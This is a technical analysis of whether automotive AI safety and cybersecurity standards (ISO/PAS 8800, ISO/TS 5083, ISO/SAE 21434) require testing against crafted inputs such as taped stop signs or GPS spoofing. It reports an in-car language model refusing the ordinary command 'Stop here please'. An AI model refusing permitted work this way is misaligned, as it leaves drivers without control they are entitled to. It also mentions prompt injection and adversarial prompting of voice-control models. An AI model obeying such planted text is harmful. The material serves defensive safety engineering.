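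The life cycle begins when the vehicle-level team allocates safety requirements to the AI system. The AI team refines them, chooses a design, prepares data, and trains and tests the model. It also analyses errors and monitors the system once the vehicle is on the road. If the AI system can't meet a requirement, the vehicle-level team may have to change the requirement or add protection elsewhere. Each phase produces documents used as evidence in the assurance argument.

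Clauses 7 to 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 each have a subclause headed "General requirements", and these subclauses probably contain most of the binding sentences. Hawkins (2025) restates many of these requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. He belongs to the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee and is the first author of the AMLAS guidance.

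His report is good evidence of what a team must do when it sets requirements, designs the system, prepares data and runs tests. But it lists no requirements from the clauses on assurance arguments, safety analysis or operation, and he notes that his example doesn't address every requirement. A topic missing from his list may therefore still appear in the document.

### Misuse, abuse and attack in ISO 21448

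*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO 21448 as covering functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. Foreseeable misuse includes using a motorway feature on an unsuitable road. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse. Feature abuse is deliberate action that clearly violates the system's intended use, such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects a hand.

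A stranger who puts tape on a stop sign fits neither exclusion well. The stranger isn't using the car's driving feature, so they can hardly be abusing it, and they don't touch the car's electronics. ISO 21448 does cover foreseeable misuse by other road participants, and a team could include the tape as such misuse. The SMIRK team read the cybersecurity exclusion more widely and left out all attacks.

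The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO publishes in full, does not exclude attacks or abuse. It excludes mopeds, unique systems in special vehicles, the development of AI outside the vehicle and specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Otherwise, the type of error determines what is in scope: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI. Under the plain wording, missing a stop sign because of tape is an output insufficiency, regardless of who applied the tape.

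One argument that ISO/PAS 8800 nevertheless inherits the exclusion is that ISO calls it a tailoring or extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and an extension of ISO 21448 might be expected to keep the same limits. In the original project proposal, ISO also described the document's subject as the "insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour" of AI, which matches the subjects of those two standards. However, ISO also drew on Annex B of ISO/TS 5083. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives that annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", so the source material may not have been limited to safety.

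A table in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 lists five related publications: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083, an AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989) and a report on AI in safety functions (ISO/IEC TR 5469). The absence of ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, is weak evidence that the committee set security aside, because the table covers only publications on AI safety. The table also omits a report on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, even though the introduction recommends it.

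The normative references, which clause 2 lists as the documents a user needs in order to apply the text, would be better evidence. The list must be short, because the clause starts on page 1, after the scope, and the definitions begin on page 2. Anyone with a copy of ISO/PAS 8800 can quickly check whether the list includes ISO/SAE 21434. If it does, the reference would bind a carmaker only as far as the clauses that cite it do.

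In practice, the exclusion can carry over even if ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't state it. Hazard analysis takes place at vehicle level, outside ISO/PAS 8800. If the team doing it leaves out tampering because of the scope of ISO 21448, it won't allocate any requirement about altered signs to the AI system. The AI team can then follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully without ever having to address altered signs.

### Causes, requirements and the input space

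Clause 6.7 contains a causal model, which ISO says it uses to derive safety requirements and risk reduction measures. The clause's headings cover a chain of cause and effect, classes of root cause, and the classification of errors by their impact on safety.

A sign altered with tape fits such a chain. The root cause might be that the model relies too much on one part of the sign. The tape is the triggering condition, ISO 21448's term for a circumstance that sets off the hazardous behaviour. The missed sign is the AI error, and the car driving into the junction is the hazard. A leaf in the same place could produce the same chain. But each chain describes one trigger, and a team that traces a few likely chains learns little about how many other triggers an attacker could find.

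According to Hawkins's restatement of ISO/PAS 8800, the AI team's refined requirements can trace to allocated safety requirements, assumptions or critical scenarios, or they can address the root causes, influencing factors and triggering conditions behind functional insufficiencies. A requirement about tape would qualify either way, but nothing he restates requires a team to look for triggers that an attacker would choose.

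The team must, however, justify its refined requirements as a reasonable way to achieve the allocated ones or to prevent functional insufficiencies. If the allocated requirement is to detect any stop sign on the planned path, and the refined ones cover only weather, light and dirt, a reviewer could fairly ask how the refined requirements ensure that the car detects a sign altered with tape.

Hawkins distinguishes the semantic input space, which describes the world the vehicle drives in, from the syntactic input space, which describes the data that reaches the AI system. Tape on a sign belongs to the semantic space, while a faint pattern that someone adds to the camera data belongs to the syntactic space. Limits on image size and resolution don't exclude the pattern, because it changes neither.

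In his example, the semantic space includes signs with 10% or 50% of the face hidden, so a taped sign is an input the system should handle. If the AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of the input space, the team must report this to the vehicle-level team. That team could then rely on a map or make the car slow down at junctions.

But the duty applies only when the AI system breaks a requirement. The example uses the average-precision limit from the 2025 AMLAS paper, and a system can meet that limit while missing taped signs. A team with a stricter requirement for each sign would have to report far more misses.

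### Tests and safety analysis

According to Hawkins, verification must provide evidence that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements and give confidence in the "absence of unintended functionality and properties". Failing to detect a stop sign whenever tape covers one particular spot is plausibly an unintended property, however rarely it occurs, so the second requirement is one of the best grounds for demanding an attack test. However, it doesn't state how much confidence is needed, so a team could claim confidence after a modest set of ordinary tests.

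The team must derive its test cases with best practices, including a suitable combination of four methods from the software part of ISO 26262. One is to analyse the requirements themselves, which leads to an attack test only if a requirement covers attacks. The other three show more clearly what happens to a crafted input:

- Equivalence classes group inputs that should behave alike, so that the team can test a few from each group. Mud and tape that hide the same share of a sign would probably fall into one class, as they do in the AMLAS example.
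- Boundary values are the extremes of a range, such as a sign that is half hidden. A well-placed sticker can defeat the model far from any boundary.
- Error guessing relies on the testers' knowledge and experience of how such systems fail. A tester who knows the research on stop signs would guess stickers early.

An attack test therefore fits most naturally under error guessing, but the result of error guessing depends on the tester. A tester with a background in braking software may never think of stickers. Each test case for an AI component must also have pass and fail criteria, so the team would have to decide in advance how large a sticker the detector should tolerate.

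Clause 12.5.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers methods for testing the AI component in about two pages. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) report that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation, but they don't give the clauses. They say that ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities, and say nothing similar about ISO/PAS 8800.

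This comparison suggests the ISO document is less explicit, but the summary is short and not entirely reliable. Its text says ISO/PAS 8800 addresses explainability, while its table leaves that entry blank and dates the document to 2022 instead of 2024.

Clause 13 covers safety analysis, which ISO describes as "focused on insufficiencies". Abbaspour and colleagues say it is meant to detect faults and AI errors, find their causes and develop measures against them. They list fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) among the suitable techniques. STPA starts from an unsafe action, such as not braking at a stop sign, and works out scenarios that could cause it. The analyst can include a scenario in which someone puts tape on the sign, but STPA does not formally require considering an attacker.

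The analysis can also start from a failed test. Skoglund and colleagues describe how the team evaluates the risk, looks for the root cause and then changes the requirements, data, model or development process. An attack that succeeds in a test would lead to the same steps, but someone has to run that test first.

### Measures during operation

Clause 14.6 includes the heading "Safe operation guidance and misuse prevention in the field". The combination of guidance and misuse suggests that the passage mainly concerns the people who use the vehicle. A warning in the owner's manual would not stop someone else from putting tape on a road sign.

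The parts of clause 14 on field data, risk evaluation and retraining seem more relevant, for instance if someone publishes a sticker design that works against a particular car. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a need for ways to respond when a risk becomes unacceptable, and for renewed approval before a modified AI system returns to the road. Hawkins restates a requirement to identify AI safety requirements that support such measures. For altered signs, one such safety requirement might be that the car records every disagreement between its camera and its map.

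### Advice in the annexes

Annex B contains an example assurance argument about 14 pages long. The more detailed contents list in ISO's August 2024 draft includes a pattern for supervised learning and several "assurance claim points". These mark where an assumption, inference or piece of evidence needs its own justification. A team could use one to justify assuming that nobody has altered the signs on the route, or to explain why a certain attack test is enough.

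Annex B covered an "AI-based vehicle function" in the draft, but its published title refers to an "AI system". If the content changed to match, the published example may leave out protection provided by the rest of the car, such as the route check that defeated a steering attack in simulation.

Annex D discusses safety-related properties in about two pages. Pavlitska and colleagues list robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness among the model properties in ISO/PAS 8800. According to the scope, teams "can" use these properties to build a safety claim, so the scope itself doesn't require a claim about each one.

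ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI-specific definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety-specific definitions. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, which would include an attack. Users of ISO/PAS 8800 have read the term more narrowly. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate it with GPS drift, camera noise and moderate weather, while Skoglund and colleagues refer to expected variations and disturbances.

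Annex G collects architectural and development measures. In the August 2024 draft, distribution shift took up about two pages and "robust learning" at most one. Robust learning often includes adversarial training, so the annex may well recommend training on attacked images. Like all the annexes, however, it is only informative.

### Adversarial testing and value alignment

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examine large language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into actions by the car. They quote ISO/PAS 8800, which defines value alignment as system behaviour that "is aligned with human values and with the expected human intent". They list five methods that ISO/PAS 8800 proposes for achieving this: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing.

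In this setting, adversarial testing means trying to provoke a model into harmful or unwanted behaviour. For example, a tester might look for a request that makes the car ignore a speed limit. Some of the skills also apply to attacks on perception, but a team could do all of this testing without showing a camera an altered sign. The list therefore does not require teams to attack perception models.

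Feakins and colleagues call the methods suggestions and say that the document has only a few short sections on value alignment. The draft of Annex G has a passage about a page long headed "Alignment of intention", which is a likely place for the list. If the list is there, it is not binding.

### What the published applications tested

The published applications show how engineers have interpreted ISO/PAS 8800 so far.

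| Application | Disturbances | Figures | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign detection (Hawkins) | Rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | Worked example, with a test curve for fog |
| Battery charge estimation (Skoglund and colleagues) | One bit of a voltage, current or temperature reading stuck at 0 or 1 | 372 faults | Run on a trained network |
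| Hands-off driving (Abbaspour and colleagues) | GPS error up to 5 metres, poor camera images, light to moderate rain or fog | Less than 1% loss of accuracy | None reported |
| Voice control (Feakins and colleagues) | Speech recognition errors | 30 commands for each of four language models | Run on existing open-source software |

Hawkins uses the same stop-sign example as the 2025 AMLAS paper, including its 1,728 combinations of conditions. This reuse shows that an AMLAS argument fits into the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle. It is weaker evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 requires nothing more on attacks, because the example came from AMLAS and wasn't designed to answer that question. The example already uses synthetic images, so adding synthetic strips of tape wouldn't require a new kind of tool.

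Skoglund and colleagues tested a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. It reads voltage, current and temperature, scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as 64-bit numbers. The researchers fixed one bit at a time, in positions 3 to 64 of each reading, first at 0 and then at 1. This gives

$$62\ \text{bits}\times 3\ \text{inputs}\times 2\ \text{fault types}=372\ \text{faults}$$

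Of these, 24 changed nothing, because the bits were already 1. Others changed the reading a great deal. If bit 11 sticks at 1, for example, a scaled voltage of 0.4 becomes 1.6:

$$0.4=1.6\times2^{-2}\;\longrightarrow\;1.6\times2^{0}=1.6$$

Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors in the estimated charge, followed by current and temperature.

The researchers tried every fault in this set, so the experiment shows the worst effect of a single stuck bit on the data they used, but not the worst that an attacker could do. A simple check would catch a reading of 1.6, which lies outside the scaled range, but an attacker who controlled the readings would choose plausible values. Turning the experiment into an attack test would take little change, since engineers also use the same technique to evaluate cybersecurity, where they call it attack injection.

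In their hands-off driving example, Abbaspour and colleagues consider a module that decides whether the car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. They derive nine requirements as a proof of concept. One is that the module must make at least 99% correct decisions in nominal conditions and no more than one wrong decision in ten hours. If the module decides five times a second, the rate required for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours. The 99% limit alone would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, far more than the one allowed by the second limit.

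A deception that lasted five minutes would cause 1,500 wrong decisions, which the 99% limit permits but the second limit does not. However, the requirement covers only nominal conditions, so the team wouldn't have to check either limit under attack.

The module must also raise an alert if its position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, and check its GPS error every ten minutes. These rules suit a sensor that slowly loses accuracy. Someone broadcasting false GPS signals could shift the apparent position by 2.9 metres every 30 seconds, or 58 metres between two checks. The module must combine GPS with camera and radar data, which might reveal the deception, but the example includes no test of this.

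Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 ordinary commands to a voice-control program with each of four language models. The models chose the same action as a simple rule-based program in 57% to 70% of cases. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused. The speech recogniser's average word error rates ranged from 9% to 17%. The researchers mention prompt injection, in which someone plants text to redirect a language model, as a further risk that future work would have to address.

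### Criticism from carmakers, suppliers and researchers

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable requirements on the AI component. It argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't explain how to do this for level 3. The paper presents its own framework, but its criticism is consistent with ISO's decision to leave hazard analysis out of ISO/PAS 8800.

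One of their simplified examples shows how hard it would be to include attacks in such a breakdown. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors missed the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. The researchers estimate failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 and assume that the failures are independent. The chance that at least two sensors fail together is then

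$$p=p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx1.1\times10^{-5}$$

An attack can make sensors fail together. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wore clothing that defeated two of the sensors at once, the car would miss at least one in 10,000, about nine times the calculated rate. Attacks also have no stable frequency to put into such a calculation. Clause 8.6 of ISO/PAS 8800 discusses both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and for attacks developers would probably have to rely mostly on the qualitative arguments.

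Werling and colleagues also see "the potential for responsibility gaps" where the standards meet. The taped sign, which lies between ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, would be a good example, though they don't apply the idea to attacks.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm point out that a component can escape scrutiny even earlier. Under ISO 26262, a hazard with low enough ratings for severity, exposure and controllability is labelled QM, for quality management, and gets no safety integrity level. Some engineers conclude that a QM component can't cause a safety problem. The hands-off feature was labelled QM because the driver remains responsible, yet a wrong decision could still lead to a collision. If engineers dismiss such a component at the start, they may never apply ISO/PAS 8800 to it, so nobody sets robustness requirements for it.

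Pavlitska and colleagues argue that existing standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks. They propose doing the safety team's hazard analysis and the security team's TARA together, from a shared description of the system. Their safety analysis lists misclassification caused by crafted inputs as a hazard and sets a safety goal of robustness against it. Their security analysis includes an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road.

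This would give both teams a reason to deal with the altered sign and requires no change to ISO/PAS 8800. However, the researchers rate the risks using their own judgement, and don't test whether two teams using the method would find more attacks than teams working separately.

### The planned ISO 8800 series

ISO has begun work on a series of full International Standards. It recorded a proposal for Part 2 in March 2026 and registered the first two parts as projects on 7 October (ISO, 2026). *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2026) will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* (ISO, 2026) will contain general requirements that apply to any AI technology, and later parts can add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning.

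The scope of the new series covers unsafe vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors" and, like the current scope, does not exclude attacks. If Part 1 defines AI errors to include those that someone provokes on purpose, the general requirements will apply to a road sign altered with tape, even if they don't mention that case. A specific requirement to test crafted inputs would fit better in a later part on machine learning.

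The same working group started two technical reports on 2 June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). A technical report can't contain requirements, but a worked attack test in either one would give assessors an example to compare a carmaker's evidence with.

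## How ISO/TS 5083 connects AI safety and cybersecurity

ISO/TS 5083 puts tampering with road signs under cybersecurity, although its title now mentions only safety. A note to its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious modifications to the driving environment", which fits a stop sign altered with tape almost exactly. The definitions also give a carmaker good reason to use the results of its security work in the safety case. It is less clear whether the document requires this, because ISO charges for access to the clauses that would contain such a requirement, and the claim that one exists comes from a company that sells security software.

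### From the driving feature to the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves vehicle-level hazards to other standards, and ISO/TS 5083 covers them for automated driving. According to Ward's *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, the specification builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which were originally written for human-driven vehicles. Ward's company, HORIBA MIRA, led the UK delegation in the working group.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as extending ISO 26262 to cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback. That is true at level 4, but at level 3 ISO defines a "fallback-ready user", who has to respond when the system asks for help or evidently fails. A system that misses a stop sign neither asks for help nor evidently fails, so a carmaker can't count on this person to brake.

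The clauses follow the order of development. The developer first defines the driving feature, such as a motorway pilot, then sets risk acceptance criteria and safety requirements. Design and verification come next and cover both the ADS and the things outside it that safety depends on. During validation, the developer checks whether the vehicle is safe in its intended environment. After release, the developer monitors the vehicles in the field, watches for cybersecurity problems, controls changes and deals with crashes and incidents.

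All this supports an ADS safety case, which ISO describes as layered. For stop signs, the top claim might be that the car doesn't enter junctions dangerously, the middle claim that the ADS can locate the stop signs, and the lowest that the camera model detects them. An attack that defeats the lowest claim need not defeat the middle one, because a stored map can also supply the signs' locations. The map can count as part of the ADS because ISO's definition covers all the hardware and software that do the driving, including any outside the vehicle. AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 concentrate on the machine-learned part, where a team has less access to such protection.

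In the contents list, nine subclauses have the heading "Requirements and recommendations", and any binding requirement about attacks is most likely in one of them. Another 21 headings begin with "Example solution". The main text ends on page 38 and is followed by 113 pages of informative annexes. Five example solutions on risk acceptance criteria all start on page 21, so they probably do little more than refer readers to ISO's 25-page annex of examples. The examples aren't binding, so a developer can choose a different criterion and still conform.

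One purpose of ISO/TS 5083 was to quantify safety requirements. The Society of Automotive Engineers of Japan, which runs the Japanese committee that mirrors ISO's work on road vehicles, said early on that aligning the criteria was the biggest challenge because countries approached automated driving so differently (JSAE, 2021). That may help explain why the published text offers several example solutions.

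ISO also exempts any ADS that was in operation or under development before the document was published in April 2025. Many automated vehicles on the road may therefore fall outside its scope for some years.

### How "cybersecurity" left the title

The predecessor of ISO/TS 5083 was a 2020 technical report, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, usually called ISO/TR 4804. It grew out of *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper that the car industry published in 2019. The place of security changed between the two ISO documents, as their headings and scope show.

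| Topic | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safety and cybersecurity | Safety |
| Design approach in the scope | Safety and cybersecurity by design | Safety by design |
| Other standards | Separate heading for ISO/SAE 21434 | General headings only |
| Principles | Safety and cybersecurity | Safety |
| Operation | Cybersecurity monitoring and updates | Cybersecurity monitoring related to the safety of the ADS |
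| Annex B | Deep neural networks in safety-related elements, 12 pages | Safety for AI, 17 pages |

The new project began on 11 December 2020, according to DIN's *Road vehicles* listing. The proposal's title still included both safety and cybersecurity, as BSI's *Road vehicles -- Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving* shows. By September 2021, when ISO (2021) presented the work to a United Nations working party on automated vehicles, the title included only safety.

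In March 2023, Simkin gave the AI annex's draft title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI" and quoted a draft scope that included cybersecurity considerations "throughout all described steps". By November 2024, ISO's draft had dropped "cybersecurity" from the annex title and that phrase from the scope. The published scope says only that the document "outlines cybersecurity considerations".

Neither Ward nor JSAE gives a reason for these changes, but JSAE's reports show that cybersecurity remained part of the plan after the title was shortened. In its 2021 report, JSAE lists functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity among the approaches that form the basis for reviewing the safety of automated driving, and says the new document has to align with existing standards on all three. JSAE repeats both points in *Road Vehicle Standardization 2022* (2022).

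The foreword to ISO/TS 5083 lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes from ISO/TR 4804. Since the older report already had cybersecurity in its title, "connections" may mean that the new document links to security work done elsewhere instead of covering it, but the phrase is too short to be sure.

Catalogue entries are even less reliable. Shortly before publication, ISO (2025) still displayed the longer scope that it had dropped from its draft months earlier. The German name of the working group still includes cybersecurity in DIN's *Road vehicles* listing for the next edition, while its English name mentions only safety.

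### The note on malicious modifications

ISO/TS 5083 takes its definition of cybersecurity from ISO/SAE 21434, with two changes. Cybersecurity is still a condition in which "assets are sufficiently protected against threat scenarios", but the threats are now to the automated driving system (ADS). ISO/TS 5083 also replaces the original note with one about malicious modifications to the driving environment.

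This note makes tape on a sign a concern for security engineers, because under the definition in ISO/TS 5083, an attacker can threaten an ADS without touching it. The committee kept the note through several rounds of editing. It appeared in the committee draft, whose comment period Genorma, a catalogue of standards, dates to July 2023. The marked-up draft of November 2024 keeps it but deletes another note to the same definition.

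The note covers some attacks that aren't crafted inputs, such as stealing a stop sign or painting it black. These maliciously modify the driving environment, but a human driver would miss the sign too. The note doesn't cover a faint pattern that an intruder adds to the camera data, because the pattern changes nothing on the road. The main definition covers this attack because it threatens the vehicle's electronics. Together, the definition and the note cover both physical and digital crafted inputs.

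The note is weak because it states only that cybersecurity "can include" such considerations. It makes the security team the natural choice to handle the altered sign, but a team that leaves such considerations out doesn't contradict it.

### Whether security results belong in the safety case

ISO defines the ADS safety case as an argument, with evidence, that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety" for a given feature in a given environment. The November 2024 draft defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. Neither definition specifies a cause, so a pedestrian's injury counts as harm whether the car hit them because of tape on a sign or because of fog.

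On this reading, a safety case can't establish its main claim if it leaves out a known, credible attack. It needs evidence about altered signs, either its own or the security team's. A separate cybersecurity case that the safety team never reads would leave the safety argument incomplete.

A carmaker could resist this conclusion in two ways. It could define the "given environment" as one without tampering, or it could treat attacks as too unlikely to matter, since the draft defines "reasonably foreseeable" as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". But under that definition, a credible rate is enough, even if it can't be measured. Although nobody can measure a stable rate for attacks on stop signs, it would be hard to argue after years of published demonstrations that such an attack is not credible.

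The draft also defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", which can include more than the number of crashes. The public might well reject a driverless car that a strip of tape can send through a junction, even if this hardly ever happens.

PlaxidityX's March 2026 blog post, *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety*, says that ISO/TS 5083 requires the risk acceptance criteria to include the results of cybersecurity risk assessments and mandates the use of ISO/SAE 21434. PlaxidityX sells products for carrying out these assessments and for applying ISO/SAE 21434.

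The second of these claims is hard to reconcile with ISO's text. A document that makes another standard binding has to list it in clause 2, and clause 2 of ISO/TS 5083 states that there are no normative references. It therefore leaves out the safety standards ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as well as the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. Clause 5.7, on applying other standards, is about two pages within an introductory clause, and the annex that lists related standards is informative, so neither can bind a carmaker to the whole of ISO/SAE 21434.

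The claim about acceptance criteria could still be right, because the committee could require developers to take the results of a TARA into account without making the rest of ISO/SAE 21434 binding. The blog post's wording is odd, though. A TARA estimates risk, and that estimate is then compared with a risk acceptance criterion, which sets how much risk is tolerable. The actual requirement, if there is one, may be that the criteria cover risks from attacks as well as accidents.

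A carmaker with a copy of the document can check this in subclause 6.2.2, which contains the requirements on acceptance criteria. Without the text of that subclause, the safest conclusion is that the definitions call for security results in the safety case, but only one vendor has said that including them is a binding requirement.

### Altered signs in a crash-rate criterion

Security results are difficult to use even if ISO/TS 5083 requires them. The document allows both qualitative and quantitative acceptance criteria, but several of its example solutions are quantitative, including a "quantitative risk balance" and validation by computing collision rates.

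Suppose a carmaker sets a limit $R_{\max}$ on serious crashes per hour of driving, and estimates that ordinary causes account for $R_{\text{nat}}$. Let $\lambda$ be the number of altered stop signs that a car meets per hour, $p$ the chance that it then drives into the junction, and $q$ the chance that this causes a serious crash. The criterion becomes

$$R_{\text{nat}}+\lambda\,p\,q\le R_{\max}$$

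With a limit of $10^{-7}$ crashes per hour, $6\times10^{-8}$ from ordinary causes, $p=0.5$ and $q=0.02$,

$$\lambda\le\frac{10^{-7}-6\times10^{-8}}{0.5\times0.02}=4\times10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}$$

The criterion therefore allows a car one encounter with an altered sign per 250,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 100,000 hours daily, so it is allowed one encounter every two and a half days. If 20 of its cars pass the same altered sign in one day, the fleet has 50 times as many encounters that day as the criterion allows.

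The calculation needs a value for $\lambda$, but attacks have no stable frequency and a TARA doesn't estimate one. The carmaker has more control over $p$, which it can lower with a map or a cautious planner and measure on a test track.

A qualitative criterion avoids the problem. For example, it could require that no alteration covering a tenth or less of a stop sign causes the car to enter the junction without stopping. This is closer to the worst-case formula than to the average, and an attack test can provide evidence for it. ISO's definition permits such a criterion but doesn't require one.

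### Assumptions about the road

According to ISO, ISO/TS 5083 also clarifies which assumptions and requirements developers should allocate outside the ADS, a change from ISO/TR 4804 that matters for altered signs. Clause 7.2 covers external design, prerequisites and assumptions, and its general part runs to about seven pages, more than any other subclause in the main text. Clause 7.4 covers the "verification and confirmation" of external aspects.

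"The stop signs on the route are intact" is an assumption of this kind. A carmaker that relies on it would presumably have to state it under 7.2 and confirm it under 7.4. A private car that can drive anywhere will meet signs that nobody has checked. But the operator of a robotaxi service or a truck route between two depots, which are both among the example solutions, could inspect the signs or have its vehicles report any that differ from the map. Inspection would catch older alterations but probably miss one made within the past hour.

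A carmaker could also try to write the assumption into the operational design domain, which can require that certain road characteristics be present or absent. The ADS would then leave its domain whenever it approached an altered sign, and it is supposed to respond by handing over to the user or bringing the car to a safe stop. But it can do so only if it detects that it has left its domain, and a model that misses the sign gives no indication of this.

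The restriction doesn't necessarily keep altered signs out of validation either. The November 2024 draft defines verification as checking an object against its specified safety requirements, so a team with no requirement about tape can finish verification without testing for it. Validation checks whether the vehicle achieves safety in the intended environment, which, according to a note, need not be the same as the operational design domain. An assessor could use the note to ask for tests with altered signs even if the carmaker had excluded them from the domain. The developer could reply that the note allows the two to differ but doesn't require it.

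### Monitoring on the road

Clause 9.2.3 covers "cybersecurity monitoring related to safety of ADSs". It is less than a page long and belongs to the general part of clause 9, while the requirements are in clause 9.3. PlaxidityX nevertheless says 9.2.3 mandates continuous monitoring, and that clause 9.3 requires developers to coordinate this monitoring with ordinary field monitoring.

Coordination between the safety and security teams would help with altered signs, because neither team's monitoring is enough alone. The security products that PlaxidityX describes monitor for unauthorised commands, manipulated sensor data and known software vulnerabilities. But a taped sign involves no intrusion, and the camera data are genuine. Field monitoring is more likely to detect that a car passed a mapped stop sign without slowing down, but the safety team might attribute this to dirt or fading and retrain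 the model on more dirty signs. Someone has to look at the image, recognise that the tape was placed deliberately and tell the security team.

ISO's definition of an incident supports such an investigation because it includes near misses and anomalies that could lead to harm later, whatever their cause. A car that runs a stop sign altered with tape at an empty junction has therefore had an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Clause 9.2.6 covers managing crashes and incidents, so the developer should learn of these events if the car records them.

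### Safety principles and the AI annex

The safety principles in ISO/TS 5083 appear in clause 5.8, which gives them less than a page, and in Annex D, which gives them four. PlaxidityX reports that one principle is to protect the ADS against threats so that cybersecurity risks are not unreasonable. If so, the 2025 principles still cover security, although their heading no longer mentions it. However, the annex is only informative, and the principle is too general to tell a team how much adversarial tape a detector should tolerate.

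Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, which covers AI, is the natural place for advice on adversarial inputs. According to JSAE's 2022 report, the group writing ISO/PAS 8800 aimed for consistency with ISO/TS 5083, so the annex may share ideas with ISO/PAS 8800, such as output insufficiencies and robust learning.

It is unclear whether the committee deleted the cybersecurity material promised in the 2023 title, moved it to other clauses or kept it under a shorter heading. The answer is less important because the annex is informative, and even an explicit recommendation there to test perception models with altered signs wouldn't be binding.

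The machine-learning material in ISO/TR 4804, a technical report, was no more binding. The report had an annex on deep neural networks and listed the validation of machine-learned systems as the last of five key challenges. Another challenge was how to consider scenarios that nobody yet knows about, which is even harder when an attacker is searching for them.

### The next edition

JSAE first expected ISO/TS 5083 to be published in 2022, then in 2023. When the document was nearly ready, JSAE (2025) expected work on a full International Standard to follow. ISO registered a revision on 1 December 2025, but as another Technical Specification with the same title and scope. ISO (2025) says it will replace the current edition.

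The revision could settle who deals with altered signs through a small edit. If the committee moved the existing phrase "malicious modifications to the driving environment" from the note into the requirements on acceptance criteria, every developer would have to decide how much tampering its vehicle should withstand.

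## An altered road sign in the ISO/SAE 21434 cybersecurity process

A note in ISO/TS 5083 makes tampering with road signs a cybersecurity concern, and the SMIRK safety case excludes attacks. These decisions help only if a cybersecurity team deals with the altered sign. The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 are broad enough to include a stop sign altered with tape. But the standard leaves the rating method to the analyst, and its example scales can give the same sign a risk rating of either 2 or 5 out of 5.

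### The steps and the scales

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out the steps of a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The team identifies what needs protection and what harm could follow, then describes the threats and rates the impact. It works out the attack paths, rates how feasible each one is, derives a risk value and decides how to treat the risk.

| Quantity | Scale |
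|---|---|
| Impact, rated separately for safety, financial, operational and privacy damage | Negligible, moderate, major, severe |
| Attack feasibility | Very low, low, medium, high |
| Risk | 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) |
| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain |

An example matrix in the standard combines impact and feasibility into a risk value. For severe impact, the value increases from 2 to 3, 4 and 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high.

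The standard also contains a worked example about headlamps, which Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) reuse in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*. A camera detects oncoming cars so that the headlamps can switch to low beam. In both threats they reproduce, the attacker gets in through Bluetooth and interferes with messages inside the vehicle, rather than trying to fool the camera from the road. A team that models its own TARA on these cases could easily overlook attempts to fool a sign-reading system from the road.

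### From the item to the threat scenario

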